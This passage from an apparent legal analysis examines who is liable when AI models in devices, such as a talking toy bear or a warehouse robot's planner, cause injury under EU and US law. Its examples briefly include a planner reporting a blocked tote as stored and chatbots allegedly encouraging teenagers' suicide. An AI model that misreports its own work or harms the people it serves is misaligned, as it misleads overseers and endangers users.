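Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. The recitals list AI systems as an example of software but don't mention AI models. A hosted model that answers requests is software in any ordinary sense. A company that publishes weights could argue that they are only a file of numbers, and therefore information, which is not a product under the directive. That argument seems weak, because the weights determine what a robot does when its computer runs them.

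The directive's exclusion of information is a more serious problem for a family suing over the bear. If the bear tells a child where the matches are, the toy maker could argue that the bear's words are information, like the content of an e-book, which the directive doesn't cover. The family's best answer is that the bear itself is the defective product, because its software composed the sentence for a three-year-old, while an e-book only stores what an author wrote. Courts haven't yet settled this.

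### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person "is entitled to expect". Courts must judge that expectation by what the public at large may expect, given the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes a worker's lapse of concentration and the way children behave. If a talking bear for three-year-olds gives dangerous advice, its maker therefore can't defend it by saying that no sensible person would follow that advice.

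Warnings don't make a defective product safe. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a blanket warning that the model may make mistakes gives the manufacturer little protection against an injured person's claim. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

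The integrator isn't responsible for an internet company's outage, but its robot may be defective if it drops its load when the connection fails. Releasing a better model doesn't by itself prove the old one was defective, so companies can improve a planner without admitting fault.

### Whether the model is a component

The integrator, as the device's manufacturer, is liable for the whole device, including any defective component it chose to build in. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the device defective. A component can be any tangible or intangible item, so model weights stored in the device almost certainly qualify.

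A hosted model probably qualifies as a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive treats related services as a kind of component. Without the model, the bear can't talk and the robot can't plan. The recitals give the similar example of a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking.

The company that trained a model should count as a manufacturer under the directive, even if it only offers the model as a service. Article 8 makes the "manufacturer" of a component liable, and the recitals treat software as a product, even when customers rent it as a service, and its developer as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't apply to services as such, so a cloud reseller that only runs another company's model has a better case that it provides a service and manufactures nothing.

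The integrator's responsibility for components depends on "manufacturer's control", which includes anything the integrator authorises or consents to, even if another company does the work. FoloToy let owners choose their bear's AI model from a web page, and a toy maker that offers such a choice has probably consented to every model on the list. If an owner modifies the bear to use a model the toy maker never approved, the toy maker has not consented merely because its design made this possible. An injured person would then have to claim against the provider of that model.

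The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. An integrator that builds such software into a robot is liable for the software's defects, while the developer is not. It is unclear whether this exception covers Meta's Muse Glimmer. Meta charges nothing for the weights, and publishing software on an open repository doesn't normally count as supplying it commercially. But free supply can still be commercial, and Meta has business reasons for giving models away. The exception would be harder to apply to Llama 4, because its usage policy restricts what people may do with it.

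### Getting evidence from the companies

The worker has to prove that the product was defective, that it caused the injury and what the losses were. Most of the evidence is on the companies' computers. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile documents that don't exist, such as a readable summary of the robot's logs. Courts have to protect trade secrets, but they can do so by limiting who sees the documents rather than refusing access.

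The duty to disclose evidence covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the worker sues only the integrator, the integrator can hand over its risk assessment and the planner's replies, but not the model provider's internal test results. The directive leaves it to national law whether companies outside the lawsuit must disclose evidence, so the worker's lawyer has a good reason to sue the model provider as well.

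A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. In technically complex cases, Article 10(4) requires a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty proving the claim after disclosure to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make proof even easier, although the directive doesn't clearly allow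 it.

The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. The presumptions will usually help the worker more against the integrator than against the model provider, because the provider is liable only if its model was defective. If a tote falls because the robot left it hanging over an edge, that is good evidence that the robot was defective, but it doesn't show whether the planner, the camera or the gripper was at fault.

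### What compliance with safety rules proves

If a robot lacks a protective stop that the Machinery Regulation requires and runs into a worker, the worker can rely on the presumption of defect. If the robot complies with every rule, the court takes that into account but can still find it defective. A CE mark is therefore useful evidence, but compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. This will be rare for a robot because its manufacturer usually has several ways to comply.

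The presumption applies only if the broken rule is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A bear that fails to mark its synthetic speech may violate the AI Act, but this doesn't trigger the presumption if the bear burns someone, because the marking rule isn't meant to prevent burns. Breaking Anthropic's usage policy doesn't trigger it either, because the policy is a contract. Still, a robot without the independent limits that Anthropic requires would look bad in court. According to the recitals, the presumption also applies if the law requires a product to record its operation and the product has no means of doing so.

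The documents an integrator writes for certification can also become evidence against it. For example, its technical file might show that it expected a fleet to leave one tote hanging undetected every 310 shifts and chose not to keep the arm below the high shelves. An inspector may be satisfied that the integrator considered the risk, but a court may still conclude that people walking in the aisle were entitled to more safety.

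### When the component maker can blame the device

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, which suits mechanical parts well. For example, a supplier that made a bracket too thin can use the defence if the robot maker's drawing required that thickness.

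An integrator gives the provider of a general model no such drawing, because the model exists before the integrator has designed anything. The integrator does send standing instructions with every request, such as telling the model to be a cheerful teddy bear. Read literally, these are instructions from the device manufacturer to the component manufacturer. But the law's wording seems to concern how a supplier makes a part, and nobody at the model provider reads the text before the model answers. The provider doesn't need to establish that the standing instructions count as instructions in this sense, because it can treat them as part of the bear's design.

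It is harder to decide when a defect is "attributable" to the design, since Article 11 doesn't specify whether the design has to be the only cause. If any contribution were enough, model providers would almost always escape, because an integrator could nearly always have added another sensor or filter. If the design had to be the sole cause, the defence would almost never work for a general model, whose training affects everything it does. A sensible test would be whether the model would have been safe in a competently designed device of the same kind. On that test, some likely disputes might turn out as follows:

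| What happened | The model provider's argument | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The toy maker told the model to answer every question, and the bear said where the matches were | Without that instruction, the model sends the child to an adult | Strong |
| The bear had careful instructions, but the model stopped following them after an hour | The toy maker should have limited the length of conversations | Moderate, if the provider had published the problem |
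| The planner reported a blocked tote as stored, and it fell | The robot should have had a shelf sensor | Moderate, because both companies could have prevented it |
| The camera supplied poorer images than the provider specified | The model judges the shelf correctly with proper images | Strong |
| The provider changed the planner overnight, and the new version misplaced totes | The robot should have tolerated any version | Weak |

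A usage policy can support the defence but can't replace it. Google could argue that a toy maker made a bad design choice by ignoring Google's ban on products for under-18s. That argument would be good if the toy maker had hidden its product from Google, but weaker if Google knew about the toy and kept supplying the model.

The defence protects the component manufacturer completely or not at all. If it succeeds, the model provider owes the worker nothing under the directive, and the integrator can't use the directive's right of recourse to recover part of the compensation from the provider. If the company that sold the robot to the worker's employer has since gone bankrupt, the worker may then have no solvent defendant left.

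### When the model changes after the sale

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects caused by software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television's manufacturer is liable for a defect in the app, alongside the app's maker, even if the defect appears only after the sale.

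The same reasoning applies to a hosted planner. An integrator that builds a robot around a service the provider may update has probably consented to the updates. It is then liable for a new version that it didn't make, may not have noticed and perhaps couldn't refuse. This is harsh on the integrator, but the worker had even less influence over the update. The model provider can't use the defence either, because it still controls the software it hosts.

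A company that publishes weights and never updates them has a better argument that its control ended at publication, so hosting a model increases a provider's exposure to claims as well as its power to fix faults. Hosting also affects the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. For a hosted model, that time extends for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence can fail for a bear sold in 2027 if researchers learn to detect its fault in 2028. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith.

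Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. This could include a company that fits used robots with faster drives and resells them. The company can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect.

Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update doesn't. Model providers that signed the EU's code of practice keep their documentation for ten years after the model's release, which may be too short. If a robot sold in June 2029 uses a model released in September 2026, people can bring claims until June 2039, almost three years after the provider may have discarded the documents.

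### Whether the model provider should be liable

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a customised model's output as the joint product of its original developer and the company that adapted it. They argue that the developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that come only from how someone else uses the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. They also argue that a company that substantially modifies the model should become the "manufacturer" under the directive and the model's new provider under the AI Act. Their test for a substantial modification considers both how much computation was used and whether the change adds or increases risks. Including risk makes sense for robots, because even light fine-tuning can change every movement of a robot's arm.

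They also suggest a practical way to find the source of a fault. If someone has kept the original model, an expert can give it the same task as the adapted one. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, the fault probably lies in the adaptation or the device. This test would give courts useful evidence for the component manufacturer's defence, but it could favour model providers too much. A model that passes may still have a weakness that any talking toy would expose, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. The expert should therefore also test the original model in a competently designed bear.

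There is also an economic case for holding model providers liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a developer that can pay to make its AI more accurate and a user who can pay to check the AI's advice. The user can't see how much the developer invested, and the checks catch only some errors. Making the user liable for harm to others gives the user good reason to check but gives the developer less reason to invest. They find that user liability works better only when getting people to check is critical, and that developer liability works better once the technology is accurate enough to do without checks.

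The model leaves out the device manufacturer, so it can't be used to settle the dispute between an integrator and its supplier. But nobody can check each of a planner's 1,600 calls in a shift, so there is a case for giving the provider a strong reason to prevent errors. The integrator can still check where the totes end up, so it needs a reason to install sensors. Making both companies liable gives each an incentive, as long as the courts divide the cost sensibly.

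### Collecting the money and dividing the cost

If the integrator and the model provider are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the worker can collect the whole amount from either one. The worker doesn't have to calculate each company's share or wait for them to agree on it. If the integrator is bankrupt, the model provider has to pay everything.

A mistake by someone else doesn't reduce the worker's claim. If the logistics company should have kept people out of the aisle, the integrator still owes full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of that from the logistics company. The worker's own carelessness can reduce the compensation. In the bear example, the wording of Article 13 suggests that a parent who left matches within reach counts as a third party, so the parent's mistake wouldn't reduce the child's compensation.

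Neither a contract nor national law can limit what the companies owe the injured person. A liability cap in the API terms therefore doesn't affect the worker's claim, but it can affect recourse, which is a claim by the company that paid against the other company. The directive confirms this right but leaves the details, including how to divide the cost, to national law.

A device manufacturer can't seek recourse from the maker of a defective software component if it waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The EU defines these as companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting linked companies. A start-up that supplies the bear's speech recognition might qualify, but OpenAI and Google don't.

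It is less clear whether a large model provider can obtain the same protection through its contract terms, and national courts will have to decide. The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, which suggests that companies may divide liability between themselves as they like. But an integrator could reply that the rule for small companies would be pointless if every company could get the same waiver.

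### When the manufacturer is abroad or unknown

A child injured by a toy from outside the EU can still claim against its manufacturer, but enforcing a judgment abroad may be slow or impossible. The directive therefore makes other companies liable too:

1. The importer and any authorised representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU are liable alongside the manufacturer.
2. If the EU has neither, a fulfilment company is liable. This is a business that provides at least two of the services of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods it doesn't own. Ordinary postal and parcel services don't count.
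3. If the family can't identify any of these companies in the EU, it can ask the shop to name one, or to name its own supplier. A shop that fails to do so within a month is liable itself.
4. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as a shop, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the toy.

Denmark also proposes to keep its own fault-based rule for distributors, according to Reed Smith. Once the injured person has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, the distributor has to prove that it didn't make the product dangerous.

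If a family bought a toy in the EU and nobody could find its maker, as with the toy the BBC tested, these rules would help them. A marketplace that stores and posts the toy for the seller could be liable as a fulfilment company if the toy had no EU importer or representative. But if the seller posts the toy straight from China and the marketplace clearly presents itself as an intermediary, there may be nobody in the EU to sue. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

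The model provider could then be the easiest company to find. A family that knows which model the toy used can claim against the provider as the maker of a defective component, but would still have to overcome the provider's defences. A rule requiring disclosure of the model used in a toy would therefore help injured families as well as parents who just want to know.

### The law the EU abandoned

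The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. De Chiara and colleagues write that the withdrawal meant losing a proposed presumption of fault for AI operators, which would have covered a broad range of damage.

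The withdrawal matters little to the injured worker's claim against the integrator, because the product liability directive provides similar help without requiring proof of fault. It matters more to the logistics company that lost its stock, because it has to rely on its contract or on national fault rules. It also matters if the worker sues the logistics company for running the robot carelessly. The company isn't the manufacturer, so the worker would have to prove fault without the presumptions in either directive, and national rules on workplace accidents may restrict the claim further.

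## Who pays for an injury under US tort law

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's product liability directive. Injured people rely mainly on tort law, which judges in each state have built up case by case, so a worker in Florida can receive a very different sum from a worker in Maryland with the same injury. State courts often borrow from the Restatements, summaries of the law published by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, but a Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

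### Why an injured worker sues the suppliers

If a tote falls on a warehouse worker in the United States, the worker usually can't sue the logistics company that employs them. State workers' compensation schemes pay an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages, regardless of fault, and in exchange protect the employer from most lawsuits. They generally pay nothing for pain and suffering. A worker who wants full compensation has to sue somebody else, usually the companies that supplied the machine.

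The logistics company may have done the most to cause the accident, for example by sending people into an aisle while the robot was stacking high shelves. But the worker's lawyer still has a strong reason to blame the accident on a fault in the robot or its planner.

Companies related to the employer don't always share its protection from injury lawsuits. In 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan car parts factory. She worked for Ventra Ionia, an affiliate of the parts maker Flex-N-Gate. Her husband sued Flex-N-Gate, which argued that workers' compensation law barred his claims. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan refused to dismiss them on that ground. A logistics group that buys its robots through one company and employs its warehouse staff through another could face the same kind of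 claim.

### Negligence and the three kinds of defect

To win a negligence claim, an injured worker has to prove that a company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused the injury. A company that took reasonable care isn't liable in negligence, even if the injury is severe.

Product liability concentrates on the product. The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc* (2016) sets out the three kinds of defect that US courts recognise:

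- A manufacturing defect makes a product differ from what its maker intended, as when a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass.
- A design defect makes a product dangerous even though the factory built it correctly.
- A warning defect is a lack of adequate warnings or instructions about risks that the maker knew or could have known.

A maker is strictly liable for manufacturing defects, however careful it was, but these defects will be rare in AI models. A corrupted copy of the weights might count, or a server that ran the wrong version. A planner that leaves a tote hanging over the edge of a shelf is usually working as its provider trained it, so the injured worker has to argue that its design or warnings were defective.

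In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability instead requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. According to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), few courts have adopted that demanding test, but most weigh risks against benefits in some way.

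A safer design is harder to identify for the planner than for the robot, which could easily be given a shelf sensor. The worker's lawyer could point to the extra instructions that made OpenAI's coding agent leave out fewer obstacles, and OpenAI could reply that nobody had shown that those instructions worked in a warehouse.

The integrator can't avoid liability by blaming the planner. According to the National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far*, a manufacturer that builds another company's part into its own product also takes on liability for defects in that part. The worker's claim against the integrator is therefore fairly simple, and the harder legal question is whether the model provider has to pay as well.

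### When the supplier of a part is liable

Under the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a sound part generally isn't liable because another company built it into a dangerous product. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) reviewed decisions from across the country and found that every court that had considered the doctrine had adopted it. Tennessee then adopted the version in section 5 of the Restatement (Third), which makes a supplier liable in either of two situations:

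1. The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The second rule can make a supplier liable even if its component has no defect. EU law has no direct equivalent, because it makes a component's manufacturer liable only if the component is defective.

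McArthur Davis worked on an automated line that stamped parts for microwave ovens. Komatsu made the presses and fitted each with a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stopped the line when something broke them. Another company, Orii, designed the layout to the factory owner's specifications, with a robot inside the area that the last light curtain protected. The robot would have kept tripping that curtain, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

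His own expert conceded that he was criticising the line, not the press as a separate product. The same problem could arise in a suit against a model provider. An expert who shows only that the warehouse robot was badly designed helps the worker's case against the integrator but doesn't show that anything was wrong with the planner.

The Restatement justifies the doctrine by cost, since without it a supplier would have to become expert enough in its customers' products to check their decisions. That reasoning makes sense for a company that sells presses, or one that publishes model weights for anyone to download. It is less convincing for a hosted model, because the provider receives the customer's standing instructions with every request. If those instructions tell the model to be a teddy bear for three-year-olds, the provider can learn a lot about the product without any expertise in toys.

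### A general model as a defective part

A model provider might compare its model to a raw material, because customers can use it for almost anything. The comparison would help the provider, since the Restatement treats basic materials such as sand and gravel as things that can't have a defective design. In *Webb*, the California Supreme Court described an earlier case about silicone in breast implants, in which the supplier owed the patients no duty because it met four conditions. Applied to a hosted model in a talking bear, they look like this:

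| Condition | The model in the bear |
|---|---|
| The material isn't inherently dangerous | Arguable, since harm depends on what the model says and to whom |
| A sophisticated buyer purchases it in bulk | Doubtful for a small toy maker that opened an account with a credit card |
| The buyer changes it substantially | Mostly not met, because the child hears the model's words almost unchanged |
| The supplier has a limited role in the finished product | Doubtful, because the provider's servers compose every reply |

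The comparison works better for a robot maker that downloads a model's weights and retrains them on its own data. Even then, the model differs from gravel because a company designed it, chose its training data and decided which requests it should refuse.

If courts treat the model as a manufactured part, they will have to decide whether a fault lies in the model or in how the integrator used it. The family of an injured child could reasonably argue that a model is defective if its safeguards weaken over a long conversation. A planner that doesn't recognise yellow floor tape as a boundary is a harder case, because it may be adequate for folding laundry and the integrator could have programmed the boundary into the robot's controller.

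### When the model provider helps to build the device

The Restatement's examples of substantial participation include designing a part specifically for the finished product, helping change the product so that it accepts the part, and playing a large role in choosing the part. A supplier doesn't substantially participate just by building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it.

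On these examples, OpenAI didn't substantially participate in the design of FoloToy's bear merely by selling access to its model. A provider that sends engineers to a robot maker for three months to adapt a model to the maker's robot arm is much more likely to have done so. Google DeepMind's work with robot makers may or may not count as substantial participation, depending on what its engineers did for each one.

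A usage policy that sets safety conditions for every customer, as Anthropic's does for moving machines, probably doesn't count as participating in the design of any particular product. It is less clear whether a provider participates if it reviews one robot's drawings and tells the maker to move the scanner. The rule therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the provider's engineers away from the customer's robot, even if their help would make it safer. But answering written questions about failure rates should carry little legal risk, because advice about a part is not enough to count as participation.

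### Who stayed in the lawsuit in two robot cases

Neither of these cases divided fault by percentage. The judges decided which companies could leave the lawsuit, which can matter more.

Thomas Jones worked at a General Motors plant that had bought an overhead loading robot from a German company, W+M. In 1995, he went behind the safety fence, and the robot's gripper hit him in the head and pinned him. W+M had enclosed the robot with gates that prevented anyone from entering while it ran. GM later installed a sliding gate without that protection, and the workplace safety regulator fined GM.

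In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), New York's Appellate Division dismissed the claims against every supplier that had asked it to. Siemens, one of two companies W+M had hired for wiring and programming, was not liable because it had supplied only parts without defects. W+M was not liable because its system had been safe until GM, the plaintiff's employer, changed it.

Holbrook's case went worse for the company that built the line. Flex-N-Gate had bought robots from FANUC and hired Prodomax to turn them into an assembly line with separate zones. When someone opened the door to a zone, the control program stopped only the robots in that zone. Holbrook climbed over a low wall into a zone that was still running, apparently to free a stuck part. Sensors then seem to have wrongly registered a fixture as empty, and a robot from the next zone brought in a new part and crushed her. Within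 hours, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all of it.

A judge dismissed one robot maker from the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. FANUC left by agreement in June 2021. That September, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan dismissed Flex-N-Gate but allowed the product claims against Prodomax to continue (*Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd*, 2021).

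Prodomax had argued that Holbrook misused the line by climbing the wall. Michigan law protects a manufacturer from liability for misuse only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the misuse, and Prodomax had installed the walls partly to stop people from climbing between zones. The same reasoning could apply to the maker of the warehouse robot. If the maker notes in its risk assessment that a worker might reach in to clear a jam, it can hardly argue later that nobody could have expected this.

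These two cases suggest that a company supplying a standard part has a good chance of getting out of the lawsuit, while the integrator has to defend the whole machine unless its customer has altered it. But that is little evidence, and companies often settle privately, so the published decisions don't show who paid in the end.

### Whether software is a product

Product liability applies only to products, and US courts have often refused to treat software as one. In *Holbrook*, the judge concluded that the line's control program was a product under Michigan's statute, either by itself or as a component of the line. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warned that the decision might be an outlier.

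Treating AI as a product doesn't always help the injured person. In this case, the companies themselves wanted the program to be considered a product. Michigan's product liability statute replaces ordinary negligence claims and caps some damages, so the ruling ended the negligence claim over the programming and subjected the remaining claims to the cap.

The main decision on a general AI model concerns the chatbot app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the app's developer and Google after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with its chatbots and died by suicide. The developer argued that software couldn't be the subject of a strict product liability claim. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected the developer's motion to dismiss, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. The judge treated the app as a product for claims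 about defects in the app, rather than claims about ideas or expressions within it.

That distinction is hard to apply to a talking toy. A toy bear with no limit on the length of conversations has a design defect. If the bear tells a child where to find matches, the toy maker could argue that the sentence is expression. The family would answer that the toy lacked a filter to block the sentence, and a good complaint would focus on that missing filter.

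The judge also allowed the product claim against Google as the manufacturer of a component part. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and given its developer essential computing infrastructure. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and found that Google could have substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google denied the allegations and told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

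Google's relationship with Character.AI was unusual. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how the technology began inside Google, and how Google later licensed it back, hired key engineers and provided cloud services. No one has shown that FoloToy had a comparable relationship with OpenAI. The decision is therefore more useful against a provider that works closely with a robot maker than against one that only sells access to its model.

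No higher court reviewed the ruling. The parties, including Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had taken part in its design. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so a family that sued it now would have much more reason to pursue its suppliers.

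A newer product liability suit involves hardware, specifically school laptops. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, running on school-issued Chromebooks, encouraged their 13-year-old daughter's plans for suicide. The suit reached a federal court in California in November 2026, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Google supplies both the model and the laptops' operating system, so the case may not settle much about how to divide liability between separate companies.

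In 2026, a product liability litigator writing on Mondaq still described the first serious lawsuit over a home robot injury as a future event. The litigator expects it to resemble the early Tesla Autopilot cases, with disputes over proprietary data and arguments that the user failed to supervise the machine. Lawyers for both sides would need the robot's logs and the exact version of the model, which is another good reason for an integrator to store them.

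### Warnings about another company's part

A supplier normally has to warn only about the risks of its own part. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* contrasts this rule with *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set a broader duty to warn for cases under maritime law.

Two Navy veterans developed cancer after working near pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos to function. The manufacturers had delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. The asbestos companies were bankrupt and the families believed they couldn't sue the Navy, so they sued the equipment manufacturers.

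The justices held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer has a duty to warn if its product requires another part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise this. They rejected a broader rule covering every combination a manufacturer could foresee, reasoning that it would burden manufacturers and give users too many warnings.

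Sharkey reads the case more broadly, arguing that a manufacturer can be liable for risks that others add to its product if it had reason to know about them. On this reading, the maker of an image generator might have to respond when it learns that people are retraining it to produce abusive pictures. That may be good policy, but the decision applies only when the first product requires the dangerous part.

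The requirement fits some robot products much better than others. A robot sold without a planner needs the customer to download one before it can do its job. On the court's reasoning, the robot's maker should warn about dangers that a planner is likely to create. A general planner doesn't need a robot, because it can be used for other tasks, such as writing emails. But a model that only turns camera images into joint movements is useless without a machine, so its supplier has more reason to warn about the dangers of combining them.

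The decision concerned injuries on ships, so a state court wouldn't have to follow it in a warehouse case. But the highest courts of New York and Maryland had already taken a similar approach in asbestos cases, and judges elsewhere could extend it to robots.

### Relying on the integrator to pass on a warning

Model providers can rarely warn the people at risk directly. OpenAI doesn't know which child has the toy bear, and a worker in the aisle has never seen a system card. *Webb* explains when a supplier may rely on its customer to warn them.

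William Webb developed a fatal cancer after handling pipes that contained asbestos. Special Electric had brokered the sale of crocidolite, an especially dangerous type, to Johns-Manville, a huge manufacturer that had known about the hazards of asbestos for decades. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos.

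The justices agreed that a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable customer. The supplier must prove that it adequately warned the customer, or knew that the customer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn the people who would encounter the product. Whether reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk was, how likely the customer was to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly.

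Special Electric failed on both points. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but nobody had shown that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and one salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

This decision hurts a provider that relies on a blanket warning. Every robot maker knows that AI models make mistakes, just as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous. But if a provider has learned that its new planner leaves out obstacles more often, a general warning about possible errors wouldn't adequately describe that specific danger. OpenAI published this finding, and could argue that a robot maker choosing the model should have read it. The worker could reply that one passage in a long document about office tasks didn't warn a robot maker about falling totes.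 OpenAI would have the better argument if it had also emailed its robot customers.

The second requirement is harder for providers to meet with toys. A provider that asks developers almost nothing at sign-up, as most did in PIRG's test, will struggle to prove that it reasonably relied on them to warn parents. *Webb* also notes that a manufacturer may hide a warning that would make its product less attractive, and few toy makers want to print on the box that a toy may discuss knives.

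Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye would have adopted a stricter rule, requiring the supplier to warn the customer or know that the customer was actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct buyer takes so little effort. Her rule seems particularly reasonable for model providers, which can notify every account holder in minutes.

A specific warning to the integrator may protect the provider against a claim that it failed to warn, but not necessarily against a claim that the model's design was defective.

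### Negligence or strict liability for model developers

Scholars disagree about which branch of tort law should govern the companies that train models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, arguing that general models do so many things that they need the most flexible rule available. Negligence also takes better account of benefits to people who don't pay for them. If a developer had to pay for every injury but couldn't charge for every benefit, it might hold back models that do more good than harm.

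Ramakrishnan also sees gaps in product liability, including for open-source releases and models that companies use only internally. If a robot runs on free downloaded weights, for example, a court might decide that publishing them wasn't a commercial sale of a product, but it could still ask whether the developer was careless in releasing them.

Sharkey prefers product liability because courts would examine defects in the AI instead of the developer's practices, which are often hidden. Lawsuits over drugs have uncovered risks that regulators missed, and she expects similar suits to produce information about AI. Developers that try to disclaim responsibility for products built on their models could still be liable for supplying a defective component. She wants product liability combined with regulation before release, as with medicines.

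For an injured worker, the main weakness of a negligence claim is that it is hard to prove. The developer holds the evidence of how it tested its planner, and the industry has few settled standards to compare that testing with. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a case should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety or does something closely analogous to a crime. Anat Lior of Drexel University similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data.

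With that change, the two positions are closer than they seem, because most US courts already judge designs by weighing risks and benefits, which is much like asking whether the designer took reasonable care. They differ mainly over accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The developer pays for these under true strict liability, and the injured person pays under negligence. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

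When a robot injures a worker by dropping a tote, negligence with a malfunction doctrine seems adequate against the model provider, because the worker also has a product claim against the integrator. It would be less adequate for a child injured by a toy whose maker can't be traced. The malfunction doctrine would also need careful limits, since a dropped tote may show that something in the robot malfunctioned without showing that it was the model.

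Ramakrishnan's strongest concern, which applies to both approaches, is that the threat of lawsuits may discourage a developer from investigating risks, because an investigation creates documents that an injured person can later use in court. That would be particularly harmful here, because integrators depend on the developer's findings. Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring out information, and both effects are plausible. A duty to test and publish would reduce the conflict, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed.

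Courts may soon give more guidance on what counts as reasonable care. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The claims follow alleged cyberattacks, but a ruling on adequate monitoring could also influence injury cases.

### When one company can't pay

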